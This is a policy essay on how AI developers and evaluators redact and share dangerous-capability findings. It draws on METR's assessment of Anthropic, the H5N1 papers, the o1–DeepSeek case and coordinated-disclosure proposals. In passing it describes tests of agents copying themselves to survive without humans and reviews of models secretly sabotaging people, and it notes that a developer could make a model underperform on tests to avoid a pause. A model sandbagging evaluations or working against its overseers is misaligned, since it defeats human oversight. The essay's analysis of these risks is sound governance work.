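From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes measures from several stages of training, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

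Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could turn down individual requests and controlled what METR could publish.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

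The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

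METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers told METR of early signs that it might soon.

Readers cannot see most of what led METR to these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and to avoid speeding up other developers, it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

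METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The right-hand column below shows the withheld items as Bot Mutiny lists them, next to what the public version contains on the same subject.

| Subject | What METR published | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | An estimate of about twice the earlier rate, with benchmark scores | Key intermediate measures |
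| Sources of progress | A judgement that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Bottlenecks | A finding that none was visible | Details of the bottlenecks it examined |
| Future models | The fact that Anthropic had made forecasts | Details of the forecasts |

Outsiders can argue about the benchmark scores in the first row, but they have to take METR's word on the bottlenecks, which largely determine whether the acceleration will continue. METR's descriptions of the redactions are also incomplete, because it could not explain some of them clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

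### What the missing evidence cost readers

Brinsa's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much redaction can change a reader's impression. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". None of the missing sentences described how to train a model, so a rival would have learned little of use from them.

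METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Cotra's case for publishing evidence about risk is strongest for material like this, which outsiders might help interpret.

Outsiders have already started to dispute the conclusions with the little they have. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the 80% that METR attributes to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments, and that this extra computing also deserves some of the credit. He uses a model in which:

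software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute. Progress then doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave AI with about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's result of less than half. This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the compute a company uses for experiments can grow at a different rate. Anthropic's research compute figures would help settle this, but the company treats such figures as commercially sensitive.

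Readers who cannot see the evidence must also judge the evaluator. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures are useful, but readers cannot tell whether either pressure affected the judgements that rest on redacted evidence.

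Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also narrowed what METR could look into, dropping midway through a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion that could be redacted, so a rule about redactions would not have covered this. The public knows about it only because METR was free to mention it.

### Parliament asks for the evidence

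On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment and asked what the redactions were based on. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information.

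White's reasons were that the information was highly sensitive commercially and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She did not discuss in her letter whether members could have read the evidence in confidence.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for getting the report at all. He also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. With a subpoena, Congress would not have to rely on the company's goodwill, but a company that expects one may become less willing to let evaluators in.

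This case is only indirect evidence about sharing threshold findings, because Anthropic redacted a public report about the speed of its research rather than withholding a method that a rival needed to test its own models. The redactions do keep the evidence from competitors, who see the same public version as everyone else, but nobody outside those companies can tell how much they would have gained from it or how much they already knew.

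The published part may have helped rivals a little. A developer unsure whether to spend more on automating its research now has an outside evaluator's estimate that a competitor has roughly doubled its pace, mostly with AI, and has not hit an obvious limit. Redacting that estimate would also hide the warning.

### Earlier redactions mattered less

In METR's earlier reviews, the missing material seldom affected the conclusions.

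In 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Its researchers built four simple agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gave them 12 tasks that an AI system might need to do to survive and copy itself without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. ARC Evals withheld full transcripts and some details of how it had built the agents, which made the designs harder for others to reuse.

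That choice also made the result harder to check. A finding that a model cannot do something depends on how hard the testers tried, and the details of the agents are the best evidence of their effort. By contrast, one verified success shows that a model has the ability, even if the testers don't explain how they got it. Redacting the method therefore weakens a finding that a model is safe more than a finding that it is dangerous.

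ARC Evals had even less freedom in its first pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it ran those tests under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

By October 2025, Anthropic was asking METR to comment on its redactions in public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might secretly work against people. METR read the full and redacted versions and assessed the cuts on four criteria:

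1. **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave.
3. **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any cut bore on METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR agreed that publishing these details could plausibly help competitors and would add little to transparency or safety.

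A few of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought it was right to redact the figures but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Readers of the final version learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of how the two Opus models differed. They still could not check the estimate, but they knew it existed and which part of the argument relied on it.

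OpenAI's redactions to METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 were also minor, and none affected METR's conclusions. When a reader asked about them, Lucas Sato of METR listed details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide what non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

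| METR's review | What readers could not see | Importance to METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Details of training, data filtering and internal research | Low, apart from a few figures on differences between models |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Parts of a checklist, reasoning extracts, background | None |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Non-public evidence the companies did not clear | Low, except where METR noted it |
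| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | High |

Anthropic probably cut so much more from the November assessment because of its subject. METR could judge whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users largely from the model's behavior, which Anthropic could describe without revealing how it had trained the model. But an evaluator judging how fast research is speeding up needs to know which parts of the research have improved, and competitors want that information too.

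A finding that a model has crossed a threshold for automated AI research is likely to have the same problem. For biological weapons or cyberattacks, developers can more often separate the evidence that a model is dangerous from the method used to elicit the dangerous capability.

### Making redactions checkable

METR can now disclose that a company has redacted information from a report, and whether any finding depended significantly on that information. It lacked this right in its first pilots. A developer can still hide the evidence, but it cannot present a heavily redacted report as complete.

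Marking each cut in place also helps. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed where it had removed text, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be confident that the rest was intact.

An evaluator with access to the underlying material can also catch mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. A reader who had seen only the survey summary could not have found this error. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it thought the report did not provide enough evidence for this, and METR relied partly on its own tests of the model.

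Redaction rules cover only what a developer puts into the document, so a developer that wants to avoid embarrassing redactions can leave the secret out. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that February report. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey and an internal set of research tests. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

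California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, puts some of these rules into law. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

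The five-year rule lets investigators compare the redacted and unredacted versions later, which should discourage careless or dishonest cuts. But SB 53's redaction terms do not require developers to tell readers whether a conclusion depends on the missing text, or to have an independent person compare the versions before publication. "We removed trade secrets about training" could describe a trivial cut or the removal of most of the argument. METR's statements are more informative on this point, but METR can make them only when a company agrees to give it access.

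### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous result without its method comes from biology, and the people involved gave up on it within months.

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that both journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full text would receive it separately.

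No system existed for deciding who those people were or for sending them the details. In February 2012, the World Health Organization convened a group in Geneva, mostly flu specialists. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, partly because the recipients would live under many different national laws. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Flu researchers had agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted about a year.

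The advisory board changed its mind in March after reviewing revised versions, and supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions had made the risks clearer, and members had heard more about how the details could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

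Redaction would also have come late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts. By the time the board recommended cuts, people in the field knew the experiment had worked, and other specialists could have started looking for the method.

Access would be easier to arrange among AI developers in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas thousands of laboratories and health agencies had some claim to the flu data. But those companies are competitors, and they are much better placed than most flu laboratories to profit from what they receive. The flu case also suggests that developers should agree on the recipients, legal terms and means of delivery before anyone makes a finding, because working these out took longer than the flu scientists were prepared to wait.

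### A sentence missing from the Smyth Report

Cutting a passage after publication can draw attention to it. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which became known as the Smyth Report. The army wanted to tell the public what the project had done and show its scientists what they could now discuss.

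The officials who cleared the text had written rules for what it could contain. One rule allowed the release of a fact if about fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This is roughly equivalent to allowing release when T, the time a rival would need to find a method anyway, is at most 12 months. Other rules allowed facts that competent scientists could guess from existing knowledge once they knew that the project had succeeded.

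The first edition included a sentence about an unexpected problem at the Hanford plutonium reactors. A by-product of the nuclear reaction absorbed so many neutrons that it almost stopped the reactors from working. Princeton University Press omitted the sentence from its edition later that year, but the Russian translation included it. Anyone who compared the first edition with Princeton's could see which of the book's many technical details officials regretted releasing.

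It is hard to say how much this helped the Soviet Union, because Soviet intelligence had sources inside the American project and Soviet physicists would have run into the problem once they operated a large reactor. But the deletion protected nothing, since copies of the first edition were already in circulation, and it may have drawn attention to the deleted passage.

AI companies often revise their safety documents, so the same thing could easily happen to them. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how they differed. If a method detail had been removed between versions, the appendix would have helped a competitor find it. Developers can avoid this by making their cuts before anyone outside the company sees the document. If a detail does get out, leaving it in place may be better than deleting it publicly.

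Visible redactions cause a milder version of the same problem. A competitor who sees a black bar after the words "we then fine-tuned the model on" can tell what kind of information is missing and roughly how long the missing text is. A note at the start of a chapter saying that some training details are omitted reveals less, but it leaves readers less sure which claims depend on those details.

### Redacting the invented finding

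In the invented cyberattack finding, the model initially scored 12%, below the threshold of 50%. Its score rose to 30% when the testers added inference compute, 55% when they also added scaffolding, and 70% when they also added fine-tuning. The table lists the six layers of the record, starting with the one that would help a rival's products most.

| Layer | Possible redacted wording | What a rival could still work out | What redaction protects |
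|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning recipe | "We fine-tuned the model; details withheld" | That fine-tuning is worth trying | A lot, if the recipe is hard to find |
| Scaffolding design | "The model could use tools and retry" | The general kind of scaffold | Little, if the rival already has a good one |
| Computing budget | "We used a large budget" | The useful range, by trying several budgets | Little |
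| Score | "More than half of the tasks" | Only that the model passed the threshold | Which step paid off most |
| Area | No change | Which tests to run | – |
| Threshold crossed | No change | That there is cause for concern | – |

Deleting the last two layers would delete the warning. The computing budget is also a poor candidate for redaction, because a rival can find a good one by using more compute and watching its scores, and a tester who doesn't know the budget may stop too early.

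Even with the recipe and the scaffold removed, a competitor could still learn from the four labelled scores where to put its engineers. Publishing only the final 70% prevents this. If only the 55% were hidden, a competitor could still work out from the remaining scores that scaffolding and fine-tuning together added 40 points.

An evaluator could then apply METR's fourth criterion and state whether the missing parts matter to the conclusion. The model passed the threshold before any fine-tuning, with a score of 55%, so the developer could remove the fine-tuning recipe without weakening the finding. If the margin of error on that score were eight points, the true rate might be as low as 47%, and the finding would depend largely on the fine-tuned model's 70%. The recipe would then matter to the conclusion, and readers would need somebody independent to confirm that the fine-tuning had not,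 for example, used answers from the test.

How well redaction works also depends on how much the remaining information helps the rival. In the earlier worked example, receiving the full method saved the rival up to three months. Suppose the redacted version reveals only that fine-tuning worked, and this shortens the rival's search from four months to two and a half. The rival then saves at most a month and a half, so redaction has cut the spillover in half. If that information shortened the search to one month, the rival could save the same three months as with the full method.

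## Can rivals act on a summary that leaves the method out?

In summary-only sharing, a developer can write its rivals a short new notice instead of cutting passages from the full record. Rivals learn that a model crossed a threshold, and in which area, but get no details of the method. The notice has to justify a costly pause without giving them a good research lead.

The history of reasoning models suggests that it is hard to tell whether rivals can act on a summary that leaves the method out. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model about four months after OpenAI announced it, although OpenAI had kept most of its method secret. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the announcement helped.

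### What the recipient needs to know

A rival needs to know the area of the dangerous capability to choose the right tests. "Cyberattacks" is probably specific enough. Naming one type of attack would save time for the rival's testers, but also for any engineers trying to build the same skill into a product.

The rival also needs to know how far past the threshold the sender's model went. Suppose the rival's models usually score about 10 points below the sender's on cyber tests. The rival's model is probably still below the threshold if the sender's passed it by 5 points, but has probably passed too if the sender's did so by 20. The sender could give a band, such as "narrowly" or "clearly", instead of the score. Developers would have to agree on the bands in advance, because their tests and thresholds differ.

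Describing which other models might be dangerous is harder. Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme covers "similar" models without defining similarity. Every developer knows how much training compute it has used, so the sender could set a compute cut-off. But two models with the same training compute can differ greatly after fine-tuning, and the cut-off would hint at how much compute the sender used. A public benchmark reveals less, so the notice could instead cover every model that does at least as well as a named public model on a common cyber test. A developer could avoid the pause by making its model do badly, so an outside evaluator might have to run the test.

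Rivals especially need to know whether the danger extends to models already in use, because if it does, they may have to restrict products that customers rely on. But a rival that learns that existing models are affected can also infer that the sender elicited the capability without training a new model from scratch.

The sender can leave out the method and still show how confident it is by giving its margin of error, the number of times it repeated the tests and the conclusions of any outside evaluator. A suspicious rival would still wonder about the sender's motives, but would find an evaluator's confirmation harder to dismiss than a competitor's claim.

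Finally, the notice should specify what the rival should stop doing and until when. Broad instructions are more disruptive but reveal less about the method. A pause on training all of a company's most capable models would halt a lot of harmless work. A request to stop one particular kind of fine-tuning would halt very little, but it would also reveal to the rival which kind elicits the dangerous capability.

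### Why it helps to know that something works

Even a summary that leaves out the method can speed up a rival, because news of a success can persuade a company to start a project it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose the project would cost $10 million and be worth $30 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 20% chance expects to get back $6 million, so it doesn't start. After learning that a competitor has succeeded, the company raises its estimate to 90%, expects $27 million and starts work.

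A hint about where to look shortens a rival's search. If the rival has ten equally promising ideas and needs a month to test each, it will take 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. If the summary rules out eight of them, the average falls to 1.5 months.

The first effect is small for a leading rival already working on the problem. It is also small for biological weapons, because few companies would start a project whose result they could not sell. The second effect could be large in either case if the hint is good.

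### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, using rewards as feedback. The training improved the reasoning that o1 writes out before it answers.

OpenAI published two graphs of its o1 model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The scores rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for training, and also as it gave the model more time to think. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

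OpenAI did not explain what data it had used or how it had set the rewards. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary, giving "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons. But it published some examples of the raw reasoning, and customers could immediately use an early version of the model, o1-preview.

The graphs probably helped rivals more than the scores did, because a line that is still rising suggests that putting more resources into the method will keep improving results, while a single high score shows only that the method works.

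Even so, specialists could not tell exactly what OpenAI had done. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert first guessed that the company rewarded individual steps of reasoning during training and had the model search among possible next steps when answering. He reconsidered in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, where he made the case that all the apparent searching came from the reinforcement learning itself.

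### How quickly DeepSeek followed

| Date | Model | AIME score, one attempt | Weeks after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 44.6% | 0 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1, first announced version (OpenAI) | 74.4% | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | About the same as o1-preview | 10 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1, later version (OpenAI) | 79.2% | 14 |
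| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 79.8% | 19 |

When DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview, it published its own graph of scores rising as the model reasoned for longer. An early user found that the model matched o1-preview on competition mathematics but was weaker elsewhere (*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*). DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China* (2026).

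Lambert's *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* dates the first leak about the project to November 2023, ten months before the announcement. No rival released a comparable model in those ten months, but DeepSeek had a preview ready ten weeks after OpenAI published its results. Companies may respond much more strongly to proof than to rumours. But DeepSeek could also have started work during those ten months and finished in November 2024.

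### What DeepSeek says it worked out itself

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. They say that how to do this effectively was still an open question, and none of the earlier published methods they cite had matched o1. DeepSeek therefore knew what result it was trying to match.

DeepSeek also had earlier experience with reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Guo and colleagues cite, including the algorithm they used for R1. Their main new finding was that a model could learn to reason at length and check its own work from rewards for correct answers, without first being trained on worked examples. Trained this way, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME.

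The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that DeepSeek first tried rewarding individual steps and using a search method inspired by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Neither worked well enough at scale. These approaches resemble the two halves of Lambert's first guess about o1. Early trials on two small models also failed, and the team made substantial progress only with larger ones. OpenAI's announcement didn't warn about any of these problems, and that omission probably slowed DeepSeek down.

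The supplement also describes an experiment that might show whether DeepSeek needed o1. The team applied its training to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The wording leaves it unclear whether DeepSeek also ran the experiment before o1 came out.

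If DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out, the company already had the central idea. If DeepSeek ran it later, the result shows only that a model can learn to reason without having seen o1's answers. DeepSeek could still have taken the idea from OpenAI's announcement.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1's answers?

OpenAI has a different explanation for DeepSeek's speed, alleging that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to train its own. Nolan's Fortune article *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said OpenAI had evidence of this. OpenAI repeated the allegation in a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). If the allegation is right, DeepSeek learned from using OpenAI's models, and the recipient of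 a threshold notice could not do that with an unreleased model.

DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It accepts that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them deliberately. It has not published the training data.

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), two outside researchers largely accepted DeepSeek's denial that it had copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggest the method is good enough without copied examples. Copying o1's reasoning directly would also have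 been difficult, because OpenAI showed users only summaries of it.

### Why the case cannot prove cause

Measuring the spillover requires knowing how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had said nothing. R1 arrived 4.3 months after OpenAI's announcement. If nothing else helped DeepSeek, the announcement saved it about three weeks if it would otherwise have released R1 5 months after that date, or nearly eight months if it would have taken 12. Nothing DeepSeek has published shows which is closer.

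Even with a full description of o1, DeepSeek might not have released R1 much earlier. It built R1 on its V3 model family, which it released only in December 2024. DeepSeek therefore spent part of the four months finishing a strong enough base model.

Other developers' models also leave it unclear whether OpenAI's announcement prompted everyone to start work or several companies were about to find the same method anyway. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that scored 50% on AIME, before R1 came out. The Alan Turing Institute's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that other Chinese models with similar features appeared within weeks of R1.

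DeepSeek published a detailed account of R1's method and let anybody download the model. Sun told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. A few well-equipped companies followed o1 within months, but much of the field took up R1's approach. R1's free availability explains some of that difference, but leaving out the method probably does slow down less capable followers.

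Leading rivals have more computing power and experience than DeepSeek had in 2024, so they may need less information to reproduce a method. But a threshold notice would contain far less than OpenAI's announcement, with no graphs, sample reasoning or model to question. The o1 case is therefore only a rough guide, but a capable company may need only months once it knows that a method works and what general kind it is. If a pause lasts six months and recipients keep researching, they could have the method before it ends.

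### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 looks more like a notice that a capability threshold had been crossed. The model's cyber abilities caused widespread alarm, and Anthropic did not release it to the public. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details as sensitive, although it gave outside reviewers more than it published. Most rivals could therefore learn that the model was unusually capable but could not query it themselves.

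OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in UK AISI's narrow cyber tests. Both models solved almost all of the tasks, so they may still differ in capability on harder ones. OpenAI was already developing a more capable generation of models when Anthropic made its announcement, so the similar scores could result from parallel work.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 about three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the model was still well behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The announcement was evidently not enough for Moonshot to catch up by then. Either not knowing the method or a shortage of chips could explain this.

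The strength of a rival's claim to have matched Mythos Preview would also depend on how it tested its model. Finding an unknown flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising one in a short extract already identified as faulty. A fair comparison would give the rival's model the whole program with no hints, and would count false alarms as well as correct answers. A notice should therefore omit specific examples of what the sender's model broke into, because they would show rivals where to aim their models and make a partial success look like a full one.

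### Tearline writing

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when a warning depends on a secret source. Many use tearline writing, which divides a report into a restricted part containing the sources and methods and a part for wider readers containing the substance of the warning. The name comes from the line on paper reports that showed where to tear off the part that could be shared.

Suppose an agency learns from a tapped phone that a group plans to attack a port. The restricted part of its report describes the tap. The port's managers receive only a warning that an attack is likely within a week, and the agency's confidence in that judgment. They can add guards without knowing about the phone. If only three members of the group know the exact hour, including it in the warning could expose the source, so the agency has to decide whether the port needs to know it.

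A developer could write up a threshold finding in the same way, with the notice above the line and the method details below it. Because the author writes both parts together, the notice has no visible redactions, and rivals have no earlier public version to compare it with. An evaluator could read the whole document and confirm that the notice matches the evidence. If developers agreed on the format beforehand, the notice could go out quickly.

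A summary in this format can be accurate but still misleading, like the public version of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators should therefore check a notice's emphasis as well as its facts.

Unlike the port's managers, who have no use for the agency's phone tap, a competing AI developer could benefit from working out what is below the line.

### A notice for the invented finding

In the invented finding, the model's best score was 70%, and the threshold was 50%. The left-hand column below forms a complete notice when read from top to bottom. The notice assumes that an outside evaluator has checked the result.

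| Sentence in the notice | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| "One of our models has crossed our capability threshold for cyberattacks." | That the capability is within reach of current methods |
| "It crossed the threshold clearly, not narrowly." | Roughly how strong the sender's model is |
| "An outside evaluator has repeated our tests and agrees." | That the method works reliably |
| "Any model that matches a named public model on public cyber benchmarks may have the same ability, including models already in use." | How good a model the method needs, and that no new one is necessary |
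| "Ordinary tests may miss it." | That the sender tested in an unusual way |
| "Please pause training and release of such models, and restrict access to those in use. We will write again by 1 March." | Roughly how long the sender expects its first safety work to take |

A careful reader can infer something about the method by combining these sentences, even though none of them describes it. If models already in use may have the ability and ordinary tests may miss it, the sender has probably found a better way to run or adapt an existing model. A rival could then put off a larger training run and try new scaffolds, bigger computing budgets and fine-tuning.

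"Ordinary tests may miss it" is the hardest sentence to decide on. Without it, a rival might trust a low score from its usual tests. The sender should probably keep it for a cyber finding like this one, since leading developers already know that scaffolds and large budgets can raise scores. The sender has more reason to leave it out when the finding is about automated AI research, where even a small head start may last, and to ask an evaluator to test the rivals' models instead.

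A sender can easily misjudge how much its rivals already know, so it could test the notice before sending it. An evaluator could show the full draft to five engineers who have not seen the method, and only the first sentence to five others, then ask each how they would try to get the same result. If four in the first group name the right approach and only one in the second does, the later sentences probably reveal it. If four in each group name it, rivals could probably guess the approach from the finding alone, and cutting the later sentences would protect very little.

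## Should the method go only to governments?

If the method goes only to governments, a developer sends its rivals a short notice and gives the details of the method to a public body. Officials can then repeat the tests, try the same method on the rivals' models, and ask or order a company to pause without explaining how they reached their result. This works only if the officials understand the method, keep it secret and do not use it for other purposes.

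No government seems to have a complete system of this kind as of the end of 2026. The European Union asks developers how they elicited a model's capabilities, but only around the time of release. American and British agencies test unreleased models, but mostly rely on companies to volunteer them.

### A warning system borrowed from software security

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a system for reporting dual-use AI capabilities to the US government. By this they mean abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, some of which can also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts while adapting the idea from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker or a coordinating body in private, so that the maker can fix it before attackers hear about it.

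A report would travel in three steps:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer itself, an evaluator such as METR, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. A coordinator, ideally a government office, receives the report, judges how serious it is and decides who needs to know.
3. Defenders respond. They include government agencies, AI companies and firms in exposed industries, such as those that make DNA to order.

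Agencies would lead working groups on the dangers they already handle. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead on cyberattacks, for example, and the health department on biological weapons. No existing agency is an obvious choice for AI systems that act on their own, so the coordinator would have to handle those itself.

In one of the paper's two scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It reports this to the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the evaluation and takes the matter to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in American infrastructure so that operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

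Defenders would probably have less than a year now. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The scenario also leaves out other American developers, one of which might have a similar model in training.

### What the proposed reports leave out

O'Brien and colleagues would not send the government the full method. Their paper's appendix lists what a report should contain: the model's identity, a full account of the dangerous-capability tests and their results, the developer's safeguards and response plans, and the computing power used for training. They recommend leaving out the model's architecture, its training data, and the techniques for training and fine-tuning it, because competitors or thieves could use that information.

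A later appendix advises agencies not to gather insights into how a developer achieved a capability, and "certainly" not to pass them to private companies. Agencies could even tell developers that they do not want this information. This proposal protects trade secrets better than sharing the method only with governments would, because officials cannot leak information they never received.

That restriction makes it harder to look for the same danger in other models. The possible government responses that O'Brien and colleagues list include ordering tests of other models that use "similar post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after the main training, such as scaffolding and fine-tuning. Officials cannot tell which models those are unless they know roughly what the enhancement was.

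Governments can check some findings without the method. In the paper's other scenario, researchers use scaffolding and fine-tuning to get designs for dangerous viruses from a biology tool, and a government laboratory tests the finding. The laboratory needs only the designs to learn whether they would work. But somebody has to try to elicit designs from a rival's tool to find out whether it can produce equally dangerous ones.

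The paper is less definite about what other developers should receive. It counts AI companies among the defenders, whose tasks include verifying that "peer companies' models" do not pose the same danger. But the agreements it proposes for voluntary reports could include safeguards against disclosure to the reporting company's competitors, and it leaves the legal questions about sharing with competitors to later research. A rival might therefore learn about the capability but probably not how the finder elicited it.

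### What California and the European Union receive

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report some test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The firmest reporting duties on American developers now come from California and the EU.

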